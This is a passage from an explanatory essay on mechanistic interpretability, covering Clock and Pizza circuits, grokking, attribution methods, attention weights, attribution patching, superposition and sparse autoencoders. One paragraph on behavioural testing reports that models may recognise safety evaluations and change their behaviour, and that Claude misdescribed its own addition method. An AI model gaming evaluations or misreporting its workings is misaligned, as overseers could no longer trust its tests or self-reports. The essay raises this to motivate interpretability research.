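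Ablations gave further support. Nanda and colleagues measured performance by the loss, which falls as the network gives more probability to the right answer. The trained network's loss is 0.00000024, compared with about 4.7 for a network that gives all 113 answers the same probability. Removing any of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Keeping only the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. The loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing, when the researchers removed the ten directions in the neurons' activations that the output weights read.

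Cutting parts out of the network improves it, and one likely reason is that training left behind remnants of an earlier, memorised solution, which only add noise. The ablations show that the network needs the parts identified in the account and can do without the rest. This is much stronger evidence than matching outputs, and researchers have since proved guarantees about the accuracy of some networks this small.

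### Clock and Pizza

The method Nanda and colleagues described became known as the Clock algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether networks always learn it. They trained two versions of a one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, where the shares depend on the input. In the other they fixed the shares, so the attention heads just added up what they received from the two numbers.

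The difference matters because the Clock has to multiply the cosines and sines of one number by those of the other. Ordinary attention can multiply because it scales the information a head moves by a weight that depends on the input. Fixed attention weights don't depend on the input, so they can't multiply this way.

Zhong and colleagues found that the network with fixed attention also places the numbers on circles, but then takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On the ordinary clock, the halfway point of 7 and 8 lies in the direction 225°. The numbers 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, have theirs at 45°, on the opposite side. The halfway points of all pairs that add up to 3 lie on one line through the centre, and each of the other answers has its own line. The lines divide the disc into slices, which gave the Pizza algorithm its name. To find the answer, the network only has to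 work out which line the point is nearest to. It needs absolute values to treat opposite sides as the same, and neurons can compute these easily.

The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The numbers 1 and 7 sit opposite each other, so their halfway point is the centre of the clock. So is the halfway point of 2 and 8, although one pair adds up to 8 and the other to 10. Even when two numbers are not quite opposite, the halfway point is close to the centre and the answer is less certain. The formulas for the score of an answer c on one circle reflect this:

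Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza algorithm depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On a clock of 12, the factor is 0.97 for 7 and 8, and 0 for 1 and 7.

Zhong and colleagues used these differences to tell the algorithms apart. They compared how a small change to each number's embedding affects a logit. In the Pizza, the network adds the embeddings, so a change to either has nearly the same effect. In the Clock, it multiplies them, so the effects differ. On a scale where 1 means identical effects, the network with fixed attention scored 0.99 and the one with ordinary attention 0.33. They also measured whether the right answer's logit depends on the distance between the two numbers, on a scale from 0 (it depends only on distance) to 1 (it doesn't depend on distance). The network with fixed attention scored 0.17 and the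 one with ordinary attention 0.85.

The most direct test kept only one circle of the embedding. Accuracy in the network with fixed attention fell to 33% overall and to zero at particular distances between the two numbers, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the reduced network's logits, and the Clock formula explained 75%. With three circles, accuracy recovered to 91%, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three circles.

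Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention set at many points between fixed and ordinary. Among those that reached 100% accuracy on questions outside the training data, the switch from Pizza to Clock was fairly sharp, and its position depended on the width of the network. Only about a third of the one-layer networks placed the numbers on circles. In the others, the numbers formed lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later analysis.

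### One algorithm or two?

In a later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clocks, Pizzas and plain networks without attention all follow one strategy. Each neuron is active only for answers that lie near one another on its circle. In the table above, frequency 1 gives high scores to 2, 3 and 4, and frequency 5 gives high scores to 3, 8 and 10, so only 3 scores high on both.

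The strategy resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies a network needs to score the correct answer well above the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed this pattern. They describe the shared strategy as a template that leaves room for different circuits, much as two programs can run the same search but store the data differently.

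In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) went further and disputed the difference itself. They grouped the neurons that share a frequency and looked at the pattern each group forms over all pairs of numbers. The pattern was a flat disc in a network that Zhong and colleagues had classed as a Pizza, and almost the same disc in one they had classed as a Clock. Two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in both. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained hundreds of networks, recorded which pair of numbers activates each neuron most, and found nearly indistinguishable results for fixed and ordinary attention. They concluded that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

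This conclusion weakens the original example, but it doesn't account for the measured differences between the networks. Zhong and colleagues compared logits and responses to small changes, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the first layer of neurons. Two networks can have almost the same geometry in that layer and still depend to different degrees on the distance between the two numbers. The theorem behind the shared disc also assumes that neurons follow simple waves, so it is unclear how far it applies to the networks without circles. The safest reading is that Clock and Pizza networks share a strategy but carry it out differently.

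Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a network that differs more. Its first layer receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, and its neurons form a torus, the surface of a ring, because they represent the two numbers separately. The researchers regard the disc as a flattened torus and count both as one family.

Other researchers have begun to look for what networks with the same behaviour have in common. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports that equivalent models can converge on the same compact mechanisms, although training fixes only a network's outputs and generally not how it produces them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) offers an algorithm that estimates whether two models share an interpretation without first working out what it is. If such methods prove reliable, researchers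 may have to tell apart fewer mechanisms than there are networks.

### Identical outputs, different responses to change

Clock and Pizza networks choose the same answers but have different logits, so someone could tell them apart by recording their confidence in each answer. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) considers two systems that can't be separated this way, because their probabilities match exactly for every answer. One system stores a separate set of logits for every question, while the other applies a single rule in which an answer's logit depends only on its distance from the right answer.

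The lookup table and the shared rule respond differently to changes. Changing the table's entry for 7 + 8 leaves every other entry as it was, but a small change to the shared rule that makes an answer one too high more likely does so for every question. Lžičař counts the independent small changes each allows. With a modulus of p there are p² questions, each with p logits. Only p − 1 of those logits can vary independently, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. The table therefore allows p²(p − 1) independent changes and the shared rule only p − 1. For p = 113, the counts are 1,430,128 and 112.

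The count depends on which changes are allowed, as Lžičař acknowledges. A trained network with a modulus of 5 gave a count of 100, the same as a lookup table, when all its weights could vary, but only 4 when the changes had to be shared. Untrained networks with random weights gave the same counts. So the method can measure the consequences of a proposed mechanism, but it can't show which mechanism a network has.

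In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 256 first-layer neurons to add modulo 31. Ordinary training concentrated the work in the equivalent of about 154 neurons. Evening out the strength of the learning signal that each neuron received spread the work over about 254. The researchers' checks found the same wave-based algorithm in both cases and ruled out the Pizza algorithm. Accuracy on new questions was similar, at 99.8% for the concentrated networks and 97.6% for the spread-out ones.

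The networks that spread their computation across many neurons performed better after the researchers deleted neurons at random. The networks that concentrated it in fewer neurons could lose more neurons to deliberate pruning, and they learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using neurons that had been nearly idle. Neither a table of the networks' sums nor a correct description of their algorithm would have revealed these differences, because the networks differed in how they implemented the algorithm.

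### Outside the tested inputs

Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 30% of the 12,769 questions and kept the rest for testing. The network soon answered all the training questions correctly but did badly on the test questions. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

The early network and the final one give the same answers on the training questions, though the early one has memorised the data and the final one can add. Someone who tested only those questions would have no reason to prefer either network. A network's answers to the remaining 8,900 questions depend on which mechanism it has.

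The mechanism also began to change long before the improvement. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the loss on both training and test questions stayed flat, but removing the five key frequencies from the logits did more and more damage to performance on the training questions. The network was gradually relying less on what it had memorised and more on the trigonometry. The sudden improvement came when training removed the memorised solution.

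*Exactness at Inference* (2026) draws a general condition from this kind of observation. It argues that a system generalises to an input outside its training distribution only if its internal representation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. Otherwise the system relies on an approximation that fits the region where the training data lay. This seems too strong as a strict rule, because an approximation can happen to be right on a particular new input, but it works well as a guide to when the modular addition network's answers are reliable. The network's trigonometry works for every pair of numbers because rotation around a circle has the same structure as addition that wraps round at 113.

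Large language models raise the same issue. A model that correctly says which month comes six months after August could be using a clock with twelve positions or its ordinary addition. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a 2026 finding by Feucht and others that Llama-3.1-8B handles months, weekdays and hours with the same mechanism it uses to add ordinary numbers in base 10, which is built from circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Either mechanism would give the right answer about August, but damaging the model's ordinary addition should impair its answers about months only if it uses the same mechanism for both.

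### The case for describing behaviour

A defender of purely behavioural description has a strong reply in the case of addition modulo 113. A computer can quickly run the network on all 12,769 possible inputs and record every logit. The resulting table is exact and covers everything the network will ever output, while the account in terms of cosines explains only 95% of the variation in the logits. The table is therefore better for predicting the network's answers.

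That is true of the network as it stands, but the table contains no information about what the network will do after someone prunes it, damages it or trains it further, and Sager and colleagues' networks differed in just these respects. A reader could also study the table's 113³ entries, about 1.4 million, for a long time without noticing that the network uses circles. More importantly, complete tables are possible only for very small tasks. Testers of a language model have only a sample, which gives little evidence about unusual inputs unless they assume something about how the model works.

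A defender can also argue that prediction is all most people need. If a bank tests its fraud-detection network on a large random sample of recent payments, the bank can get a good estimate of how often the network will be right on similar payments, without knowing how the network works. People trust many tools on this basis, and they relied on aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

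The estimate holds as long as new payments resemble the old ones. Once fraudsters change their methods, the bank has to judge which new payments the network will treat like the old ones, and that depends on the network's mechanism. A good mechanistic account can answer such questions without testing. For example, someone who knows the Pizza algorithm can predict that a network stripped to one circle will fail when the two numbers sit opposite each other on that circle.

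Testing can also change a model's inputs in ways that affect its behaviour. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, a model that passes a safety evaluation may only have learned to recognise evaluations and adjust its behaviour, and standard safety training has failed to remove this. Testers can try to disguise their tests, but to do that well they need to know which cues the model detects. Asking the model is not a reliable way to find out, since Claude misdescribed how it adds two numbers.

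The most practical argument for behavioural tests is that they work on systems of any size, whereas Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to explain one tiny network that does one thing. Behavioural tests also don't require access to activations, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* acknowledges is often unavailable. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI agents in particular need systematic behavioural tests, because they act in open-ended environments and nobody can fully predict their behaviour from their design.

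Williams and colleagues point out that well-designed tests can reveal differences in mechanism. Cherep and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Raffin and others, who compared learned programs for controlling walking robots with simple oscillators that ignore the robot's sensors. The two did about equally well on the usual benchmarks. When the researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned programs got much worse and the oscillators kept working, so the difference was visible without reading any weights.

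This argument is largely right, but the robot study depended on a hypothesis about mechanism. Adding noise to the sensors was informative because one controller used the sensors and the other didn't. Cherep and colleagues want tests that recover an agent's strategy as well as its score. They compare two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. They present their programme as a complement to interpretability. Behavioural tests can rule out any proposed mechanism whose output differs from the system's in some test, but they can't separate mechanisms that agree on every output, as Lžičař's lookup table and shared rule do. For large agents in use today, behavioural tests are still the most practical source of evidence about the whole system, and even a partial account of an agent's mechanism can help testers decide which situations to try.

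## What attribution methods tell, and what they leave out

Many people who ask about a network don't need to understand its mechanism. If a bank's network rejects a loan application, the applicant may only want to know which entries on the form counted against them. Attribution methods address such questions by scoring each part of a single input.

### Gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley scores

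The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. If a network multiplies two inputs, x = 3 and y = 4, raising x by 0.01 raises the output by 0.04, so the gradient for x is 4. Similarly, the gradient for y is 3. In an image classifier, a single backward pass (the calculation that training uses to adjust the weights) gives the gradient for every pixel, and a picture of those gradients is called a saliency map.

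A gradient describes only very small changes. Suppose a network outputs its input up to a ceiling of 1, so that an input of 2 gives 1. A slightly different input also gives 1, so the gradient is 0, even though an input of 0 would have given 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to deal with such cases. The user picks a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of anything, such as an all-black image. The score of input i is then

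(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network, x the actual input and x′ the baseline. In words, one moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the gradient for input i along the way, and multiplies by the distance input i has moved.

For the multiplying network and a baseline of zero, the point a fraction α of the way along the path is (3α, 4α). The gradient for x there is 4α, which averages 2 over the path, so x scores 3 × 2 = 6. The gradient for y is 3α, which averages 1.5, so y scores 4 × 1.5 = 6. The two scores add up to the output of 12. Integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the output and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. In the network with the ceiling, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 afterwards, so the input scores 2 × 0.5 = 1.

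Shapley scores come from economics, where they divide the cost of a shared project among its participants. For a network, the method switches the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, records how much the output changes at each switch, and averages each input's changes over every possible order. For example, the output might be the product of x and y, with both baselines at 0 and an actual value of 12. If x is switched first, the product stays at 0, and switching y then raises it to 12. If y is switched first, x is credited with the 12 instead. Each input therefore gets a score of 6.

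The two methods don't always agree. For a network that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, they give different scores at (1, 3):

| Method | Question | x × y at (3, 4) | Smaller of x and y at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast does the output change if this input changes slightly? | 4 and 3 | 1 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | How much of the change since the baseline builds up through this input, if all inputs move together? | 6 and 6 | 1 and 0 |
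| Shapley scores | How much does switching this input change the output, averaged over all orders? | 6 and 6 | ½ and ½ |

When the output is the smaller of two inputs, integrated gradients give all the credit to the smaller input, while Shapley scores split the credit because neither input can raise the output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two somewhat subjective. They prefer integrated gradients, their own method, for large networks because it takes only 20 to 300 gradient calculations. Shapley scores depend on every order in which the inputs can be added, and a small image of 10,000 pixels has 10,000 factorial orders, so software has to estimate the scores.

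Both methods' scores also depend on the baseline. The baseline x = 2, y = 0 has a product of 0 too, but with it each method gives x a score of 2 and y a score of 10.

### Different mechanisms, same scores

Sundararajan and colleagues chose their method by first listing properties that any attribution should have. One of these, implementation invariance, requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores. They think the scores should not differ just because training arrived at different weights for the same function, which can happen, for instance, when the random starting point differs.

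Under this requirement, networks that compute the same function get the same scores, so the scores can't be used to find out which mechanism a network has. One network might multiply x and y directly. Another might subtract the square of their difference from the square of their sum and divide by four. For 3 and 4, that gives (49 − 1) / 4 = 12, and each input scores 6 in both networks. Similarly, the two networks that compute distances both give scores of 5 and −3 for the inputs 5 and 3, measured from zero. Shapley scores have the same limit because they depend only on outputs.

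DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation do not satisfy the requirement. They pass the output score backwards through the network one layer at a time, replacing gradients with differences between the actual input and a baseline, and their results can depend on how the network computes its function. Even so, they don't describe the computation. If two equivalent networks got different scores, a reader would know that they differ inside but not how either one computes its output.

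### Saliency maps of random networks

Saliency maps are hard to check because nobody knows what the correct map is. Sundararajan and colleagues considered testing a map by altering the highest-scoring pixels and seeing whether the classifier's confidence falls. But confidence may fall simply because the altered image is unlike those the network was trained on.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, avoided the problem by replacing the trained weights of Inception v3, a standard image classifier, with random ones. They did this in 17 steps, from the output end to the input end, and compared the new saliency maps with the originals at each step. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change a great deal.

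Plain gradient maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, and so did those from GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly changed even when every weight was random. With integrated gradients, the bird in a photograph was still visible in the map after several steps of randomization, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. But the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as randomization began.

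In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of the wrong labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten 0, although the network had learned nothing about what a 0 looks like.

Some attribution maps mostly display the input image. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value, so when a digit is drawn on a black background and the baseline is also black, only the digit's pixels can get a nonzero score. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, an untrained program that marks sharp changes in brightness, and its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird in a map may conclude that the network relied on the bird, but the outline may come from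 the photograph alone.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 reply, argues that the test's results depend on the task. If an image contains only one object, a good map and a bad map will both highlight it. The reply's experiments used images with two objects and networks trained to classify one and ignore the other. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the right object, and its map for a trained network differed visibly from its map for a random one. So the method's failure in the original test doesn't show that its maps never depend on the network. Passing the test doesn't prove much either, since a map can change with the weights and still mislead. Researchers now use the test routinely, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which applies it to the maps of a new image classifier.

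### What one can infer from a score

People often want to draw practical conclusions from attribution scores, such as that a higher credit rating would improve the chance of a loan. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that integrated gradients and Shapley scores do not in general support such conclusions. The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Linearity means that if a network adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

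The problem arises even in a network with one input, where completeness requires the input's score to equal the output at the actual input minus the output at the baseline. The following three networks each have one input, with an actual value of 1 and a baseline of 0.

- The output is x. The score is 1, and raising the input slightly raises the output.
- The output is 4x − 3x². The score is again 1, but raising the input slightly lowers the output.
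- The output is the larger of x and 1 − x. The score is 0, but the output responds to small changes just as in the first network.

The score depends on how the network behaves all the way from the baseline to the actual input, while the user is asking about small changes near the actual input. So a positive score doesn't imply that increasing an input increases the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the input has no effect.

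Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no rule based on the scores from a complete and linear attribution method can guarantee better results than a coin toss when deciding whether a network's output depends on an input. A rule's sensitivity is the rate at which it detects real dependence, and its specificity is the rate at which it correctly reports none, both taken for the network on which the rule does worst. The two rates can never add up to more than 1, and a coin toss achieves 0.5 on each. The proof constructs a network with any chosen combination of local behaviour and score. It requires only a family of networks flexible enough to include some simple piecewise linear functions.

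This is a worst-case result, and the scores might be more reliable on networks produced by training. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of measurements in tables and three of images. They tried to infer from the scores whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Integrated gradients and Shapley scores performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, but on images no method did much better than guessing. The networks were small by current standards, so the experiments don't settle how well the scores work on large language models.

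*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a computer-checked theorem about inputs that carry nearly the same information, such as a person's height in centimetres and in inches. According to the theorem, no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. "Complete" here means that every input is ranked, not that the scores add up. Two equally accurate networks may rely on different inputs, so a ranking that is faithful to each network has to change between them, while a stable ranking misdescribes at least one.

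### The dispute over attention weights

Language models with attention seem to offer attributions without a separate method, because an attention head already gives each token a share of its attention. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether a word with a large share was responsible for the output. They mostly studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and then use attention to combine the results.

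"Attention is not Explanation" argued that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance. The paper compared attention with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word, using a rank correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The correlation with gradients was about 0.37 on film reviews and only about 0.1 on one set of newsgroup posts. In simpler networks that process each word separately, it was usually 0.65 or more.

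Jain and Wallace also expected different attention to give a different prediction. When they shuffled the attention shares at random, the prediction often changed little. They then searched for shares that were as different as possible from the originals but kept the prediction within 0.01 of its original value. In one negative film review, the original attention fell mainly on "waste" and the alternative on "was", and the network was equally sure that the review was negative. Changing the attention had more effect for hospital patients whom the network identified as diabetic, probably because a few words in their records reveal the diagnosis.

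Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention shares by hand, separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. They also argued that the existence of another explanation doesn't make the first one false.

In one of their own tests, they gave every word the same share of attention. On two of the six data sets, both made up of news or newsgroup posts, this made almost no difference to accuracy, so those data sets couldn't show whether attention explains anything. In another, they trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention. This worked, but the alternative shares were less extreme than the ones found by hand.

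Wiegreffe and Pinter then used the attention shares to guide a simpler network that sees one word at a time. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original shares, 0.863 with equal shares and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original shares evidently contain information about which words matter. They concluded that attention can provide a plausible explanation, but warned researchers not to treat it as the one faithful account.

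Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, studied how people use attention as an explanation on tasks where it agrees with other importance measures, and concluded that even there it cannot serve as one. A survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), predicted that the debate over attention as explanation was unlikely to end soon.

The disagreement is partly about the word "explanation". A transformer does use a head's attention shares in its computation, but they determine only where the head takes information from, not what information it takes or what later layers do with it. Jain and Wallace also noticed that in recurrent networks, the result stored at one word may depend on every other word. Likewise, a transformer's residual stream at "Tower" may contain information that an earlier head moved there from "Eiffel", so a share of 0.9 for "Tower" doesn't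 mean that the word "Tower" supplied 90% of the evidence.

### Where attribution is enough

Attribution can still be useful. Computing the gradient for every input takes about as much computation as running the network a few times, even in a very large network. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that gradients also correctly describe the effect of sufficiently small changes to the input. A radiologist who suspects that a classifier relies on a hospital's watermark can look for large gradients at those pixels without any theory of how the classifier works. Implementation invariance is an advantage in such cases, because the question concerns the network's behaviour, and two networks that behave identically should get the same answer.

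Completeness is useful too, if the user wants the shares to add up to the difference being explained. If a network sets a customer's insurance premium 300 above that of a standard customer, integrated gradients can divide the 300 among the customer's details. But it would be a mistake to tell the customer that a small change in the detail with the largest share will lower the premium.

For a precisely stated question, running the network many times may be better than computing an attribution score. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of ten pixels that might contain a watermark. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of the networks that respond to the watermark, with no false alarms. That many runs is practical for a small classifier, but takes a lot of compute for a large model and many questions.

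### Scoring the parts inside

Researchers who study mechanisms have the same problem with cost. To find the components that matter for "The Eiffel Tower is in", they could patch each one in turn, but every patch needs a separate run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, a prompt of 1,024 tokens involves 2.7 billion neuron activations. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate:

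estimated effect = (activation on the other prompt − activation on this prompt) × gradient of the output measure

The gradient is taken with respect to the component's activation. If the activation is a list of numbers, we multiply entry by entry and add up the products. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass give the estimates for every component at once.

The formula treats the rest of the network as linear, so it can fail in the same way a plain gradient does. Suppose a component's activation is 2 on this prompt and 0 on the other, and the output equals the activation up to a ceiling of 1. Patching lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 2 is 0, so the estimate is (0 − 2) × 0 = 0. Kramár and colleagues found that this happens in attention, where a share close to 0 or 1 barely responds to small changes. They also found that a component's direct effect and its effect through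 later layers sometimes nearly cancel, so a small error in one can hide the component. They fix the first problem by recalculating the attention shares exactly, and reduce the second by repeating the backward pass with one layer's gradient removed at a time.

The accuracy of the estimates varies a lot. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that they accounted for only 27% of the variation in the effects measured by real patching, and were on average about twice as large as those effects. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the error ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, one attention head ranked 27th by estimated effect but 7th by true effect.

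Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the part of the network after the patched component, and proposed adding a second term for how the gradient changes. With this correction, applied in several small steps, the error on a task where GPT-2 has to supply the right name fell from 18% to 3%. In another model, on a task about facts, it fell only from 69% to 64%.

Other recent work tries to correct the estimates with less compute or warns against relying on them. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, actually patch a few components and use the errors in those components' estimates to correct the rest. This works because errors on a single prompt tend to be in the same direction across components, and each component's error is similar across prompts. The correction cut the error in average effects on factual prompts by 75% to 79%.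 *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that taking the gradient halfway between the two activations gives estimates close to the real effect at the point where the model reads out its answer. But *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between estimated and real effects in one of the two robot-control models it studied.

### From a score to a mechanistic claim

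Because the estimates can be wrong, researchers usually treat them as a shortlist. Kramár and colleagues run the actual patches on components in order of estimated effect, which removes the ones that only appeared to matter. To check for components the estimates missed, they patch random groups of the remaining ones and use the results to put a likely upper bound on the size of any missed effect.

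Patching components one at a time can miss a component whose job another one also does, so even exact effects for single components are not enough. Zhang, Zheng and Wang point out that accurate individual effects don't guarantee that a group of components reproduces the behaviour. Researchers have to test the group itself. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, for example, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) picked about 200 neurons by their scores, then ablated the others in the original model and checked that it still made verbs agree with their subjects.

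Scores for components can distinguish mechanisms that scores for inputs cannot. In the two-neuron distance network with inputs 5 and 3, patching in neuron A's value from the inputs 3 and 3 lowers the output by 2, and doing the same for neuron B changes nothing. In the network that doubles and subtracts, patching the doubled part lowers the output by 4, and patching the subtracted part raises it by 2. But we can't tell from these scores that neuron A is active only when the first number is larger than the second. To learn that, we have to find which inputs activate A or read the weights that lead into it.

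## Finding the parts in a network's activity: neurons and features

Neuron A in the distance network is easy to describe: it is active when the first number is larger. In a large network, researchers first have to decide which pieces to describe. Neurons are the obvious candidates because they are built into the architecture, but from 2020 many researchers came to doubt that individual neurons have meanings, so they trained additional networks to extract features from the activations instead. In autumn 2026, several studies argued for a return to neurons.

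### Real parts and convenient labels

*Understanding AI from the Inside* uses the example of a neuron for "blue" to explain when a neuron corresponds to a concept. The neuron's activation must be large whenever the text contains the word and close to zero otherwise. Changing the activation must also move the model's output towards or away from blue things, because the first condition establishes only a correlation.

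Even the correlation depends on how researchers look for it. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) separates any interpretation of a neuron into two parts, the inputs that researchers show the network and the rule that turns the resulting activations into a statement about the neuron. If researchers look for neurons that respond to loops in code but show the network only loops that begin with "for", a neuron that responds to the word "for" would look like a loop neuron. They can avoid this mistake by also showing the word outside loops, such as in a comment, and by measuring each neuron's activity on ordinary code.

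### The cat-and-car neuron

In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others published *Zoom In*, the first article in the Circuits thread. One of its examples was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives what became the usual interpretation. As far as anyone could tell, cats and cars shared nothing that the neuron responded to, and it had happened to acquire two unrelated features. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron with a single meaning monosemantic.

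Polysemantic neurons make a network's weights hard to interpret. If a later neuron has a large weight on the cat-and-car neuron, it might detect cats, it might detect cars, or it might rely on other neurons to tell the two apart.

Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is "not a natural unit for human understanding". The median neuron in the small model that Anthropic studied scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, as Cammarata recalls in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Also in 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used a language model to explain another model's neurons. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of them were interpretable.

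### Three features in two dimensions

The main explanation for polysemantic neurons was the superposition hypothesis, on which a network fits in extra features by letting unrelated ones share neurons. The idea works even with two activations and three features. Suppose a layer has two activations, which can be positive or negative, and must record whether a picture contains a cat, a car or a tree. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, with 120° between them:

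cat = (1, 0)

car = (−0.5, 0.87)

tree = (−0.5, −0.87)

A picture of a cat gives the activations 1 and 0. For each feature, a later neuron measures how strongly the feature is present by multiplying the activations by the entries of that feature's direction and adding the products. The sums are 1 for cat and −0.5 for both car and tree. The neurons turn negative sums into zero, so only the cat feature remains. Pictures of a car or a tree work the same way, so the layer can record three features with two activations.

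Features interfere with each other when they appear together. A picture with a cat and a car gives the activations 0.5 and 0.87, and the sums are 0.5 for cat, 0.5 for car and −1 for tree. The cat and car sums are each half what they would be if that feature appeared alone. If the picture also contains a tree, the three directions cancel, and the activations are the same as for a picture with no cat, car or tree.

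The scheme therefore suits features that are rarely present. If each of the three appears independently in 1% of pictures, about 3% of pictures contain exactly one and about 0.03% contain more than one. Larger layers can represent many more features, because the number of directions that are almost perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with the number of activations, and features in such directions interfere with each other only slightly.

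Each activation on its own is polysemantic. The first rises for cats and falls for cars and trees. But polysemantic activations don't prove that there is superposition, and the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. Suppose the layer has only two features, with cat = (0.71, 0.71) and car = (0.71, −0.71). The first activation rises for both, but their directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere. A researcher could rotate the axes by 45° and give each feature its own activation.

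### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the superposition hypothesis is correct, the parts to look for are directions in the network's activity, and they outnumber its neurons. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find them.

1. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and save the activations at one place in it, such as one MLP layer. Each saved list is a training example, x.
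2. An encoder computes a strength for every item in a dictionary. The dictionary has m items, usually many more than x has entries. Each strength is a weighted sum of the entries of x plus a constant, with negative results set to zero.
3. A decoder rebuilds the activations. Each item i has a direction dᵢ, scaled so that its squared entries add up to 1, and the reconstruction is x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m, where the f's are the strengths.
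4. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

5. Researchers look at the texts on which an item has a high strength and give the item a label, such as "French" or "the name of a city".

The first term in the objective is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is a penalty on the strengths, and the researcher sets its size with λ. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with more items than activations could copy x, which, as *Methodological disaster zone* points out, would not help with interpretation. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero, so each x is rebuilt as a sum of a few items.

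Anthropic's 2023 paper used this method on its small model, whose MLP layer has 512 neurons, and found thousands of features that were easier to interpret than the neurons. Other teams soon applied the method to much larger models. According to a 2024 essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, superposition had seemed the field's most important open problem a year earlier, and the field had since made very significant progress on it.

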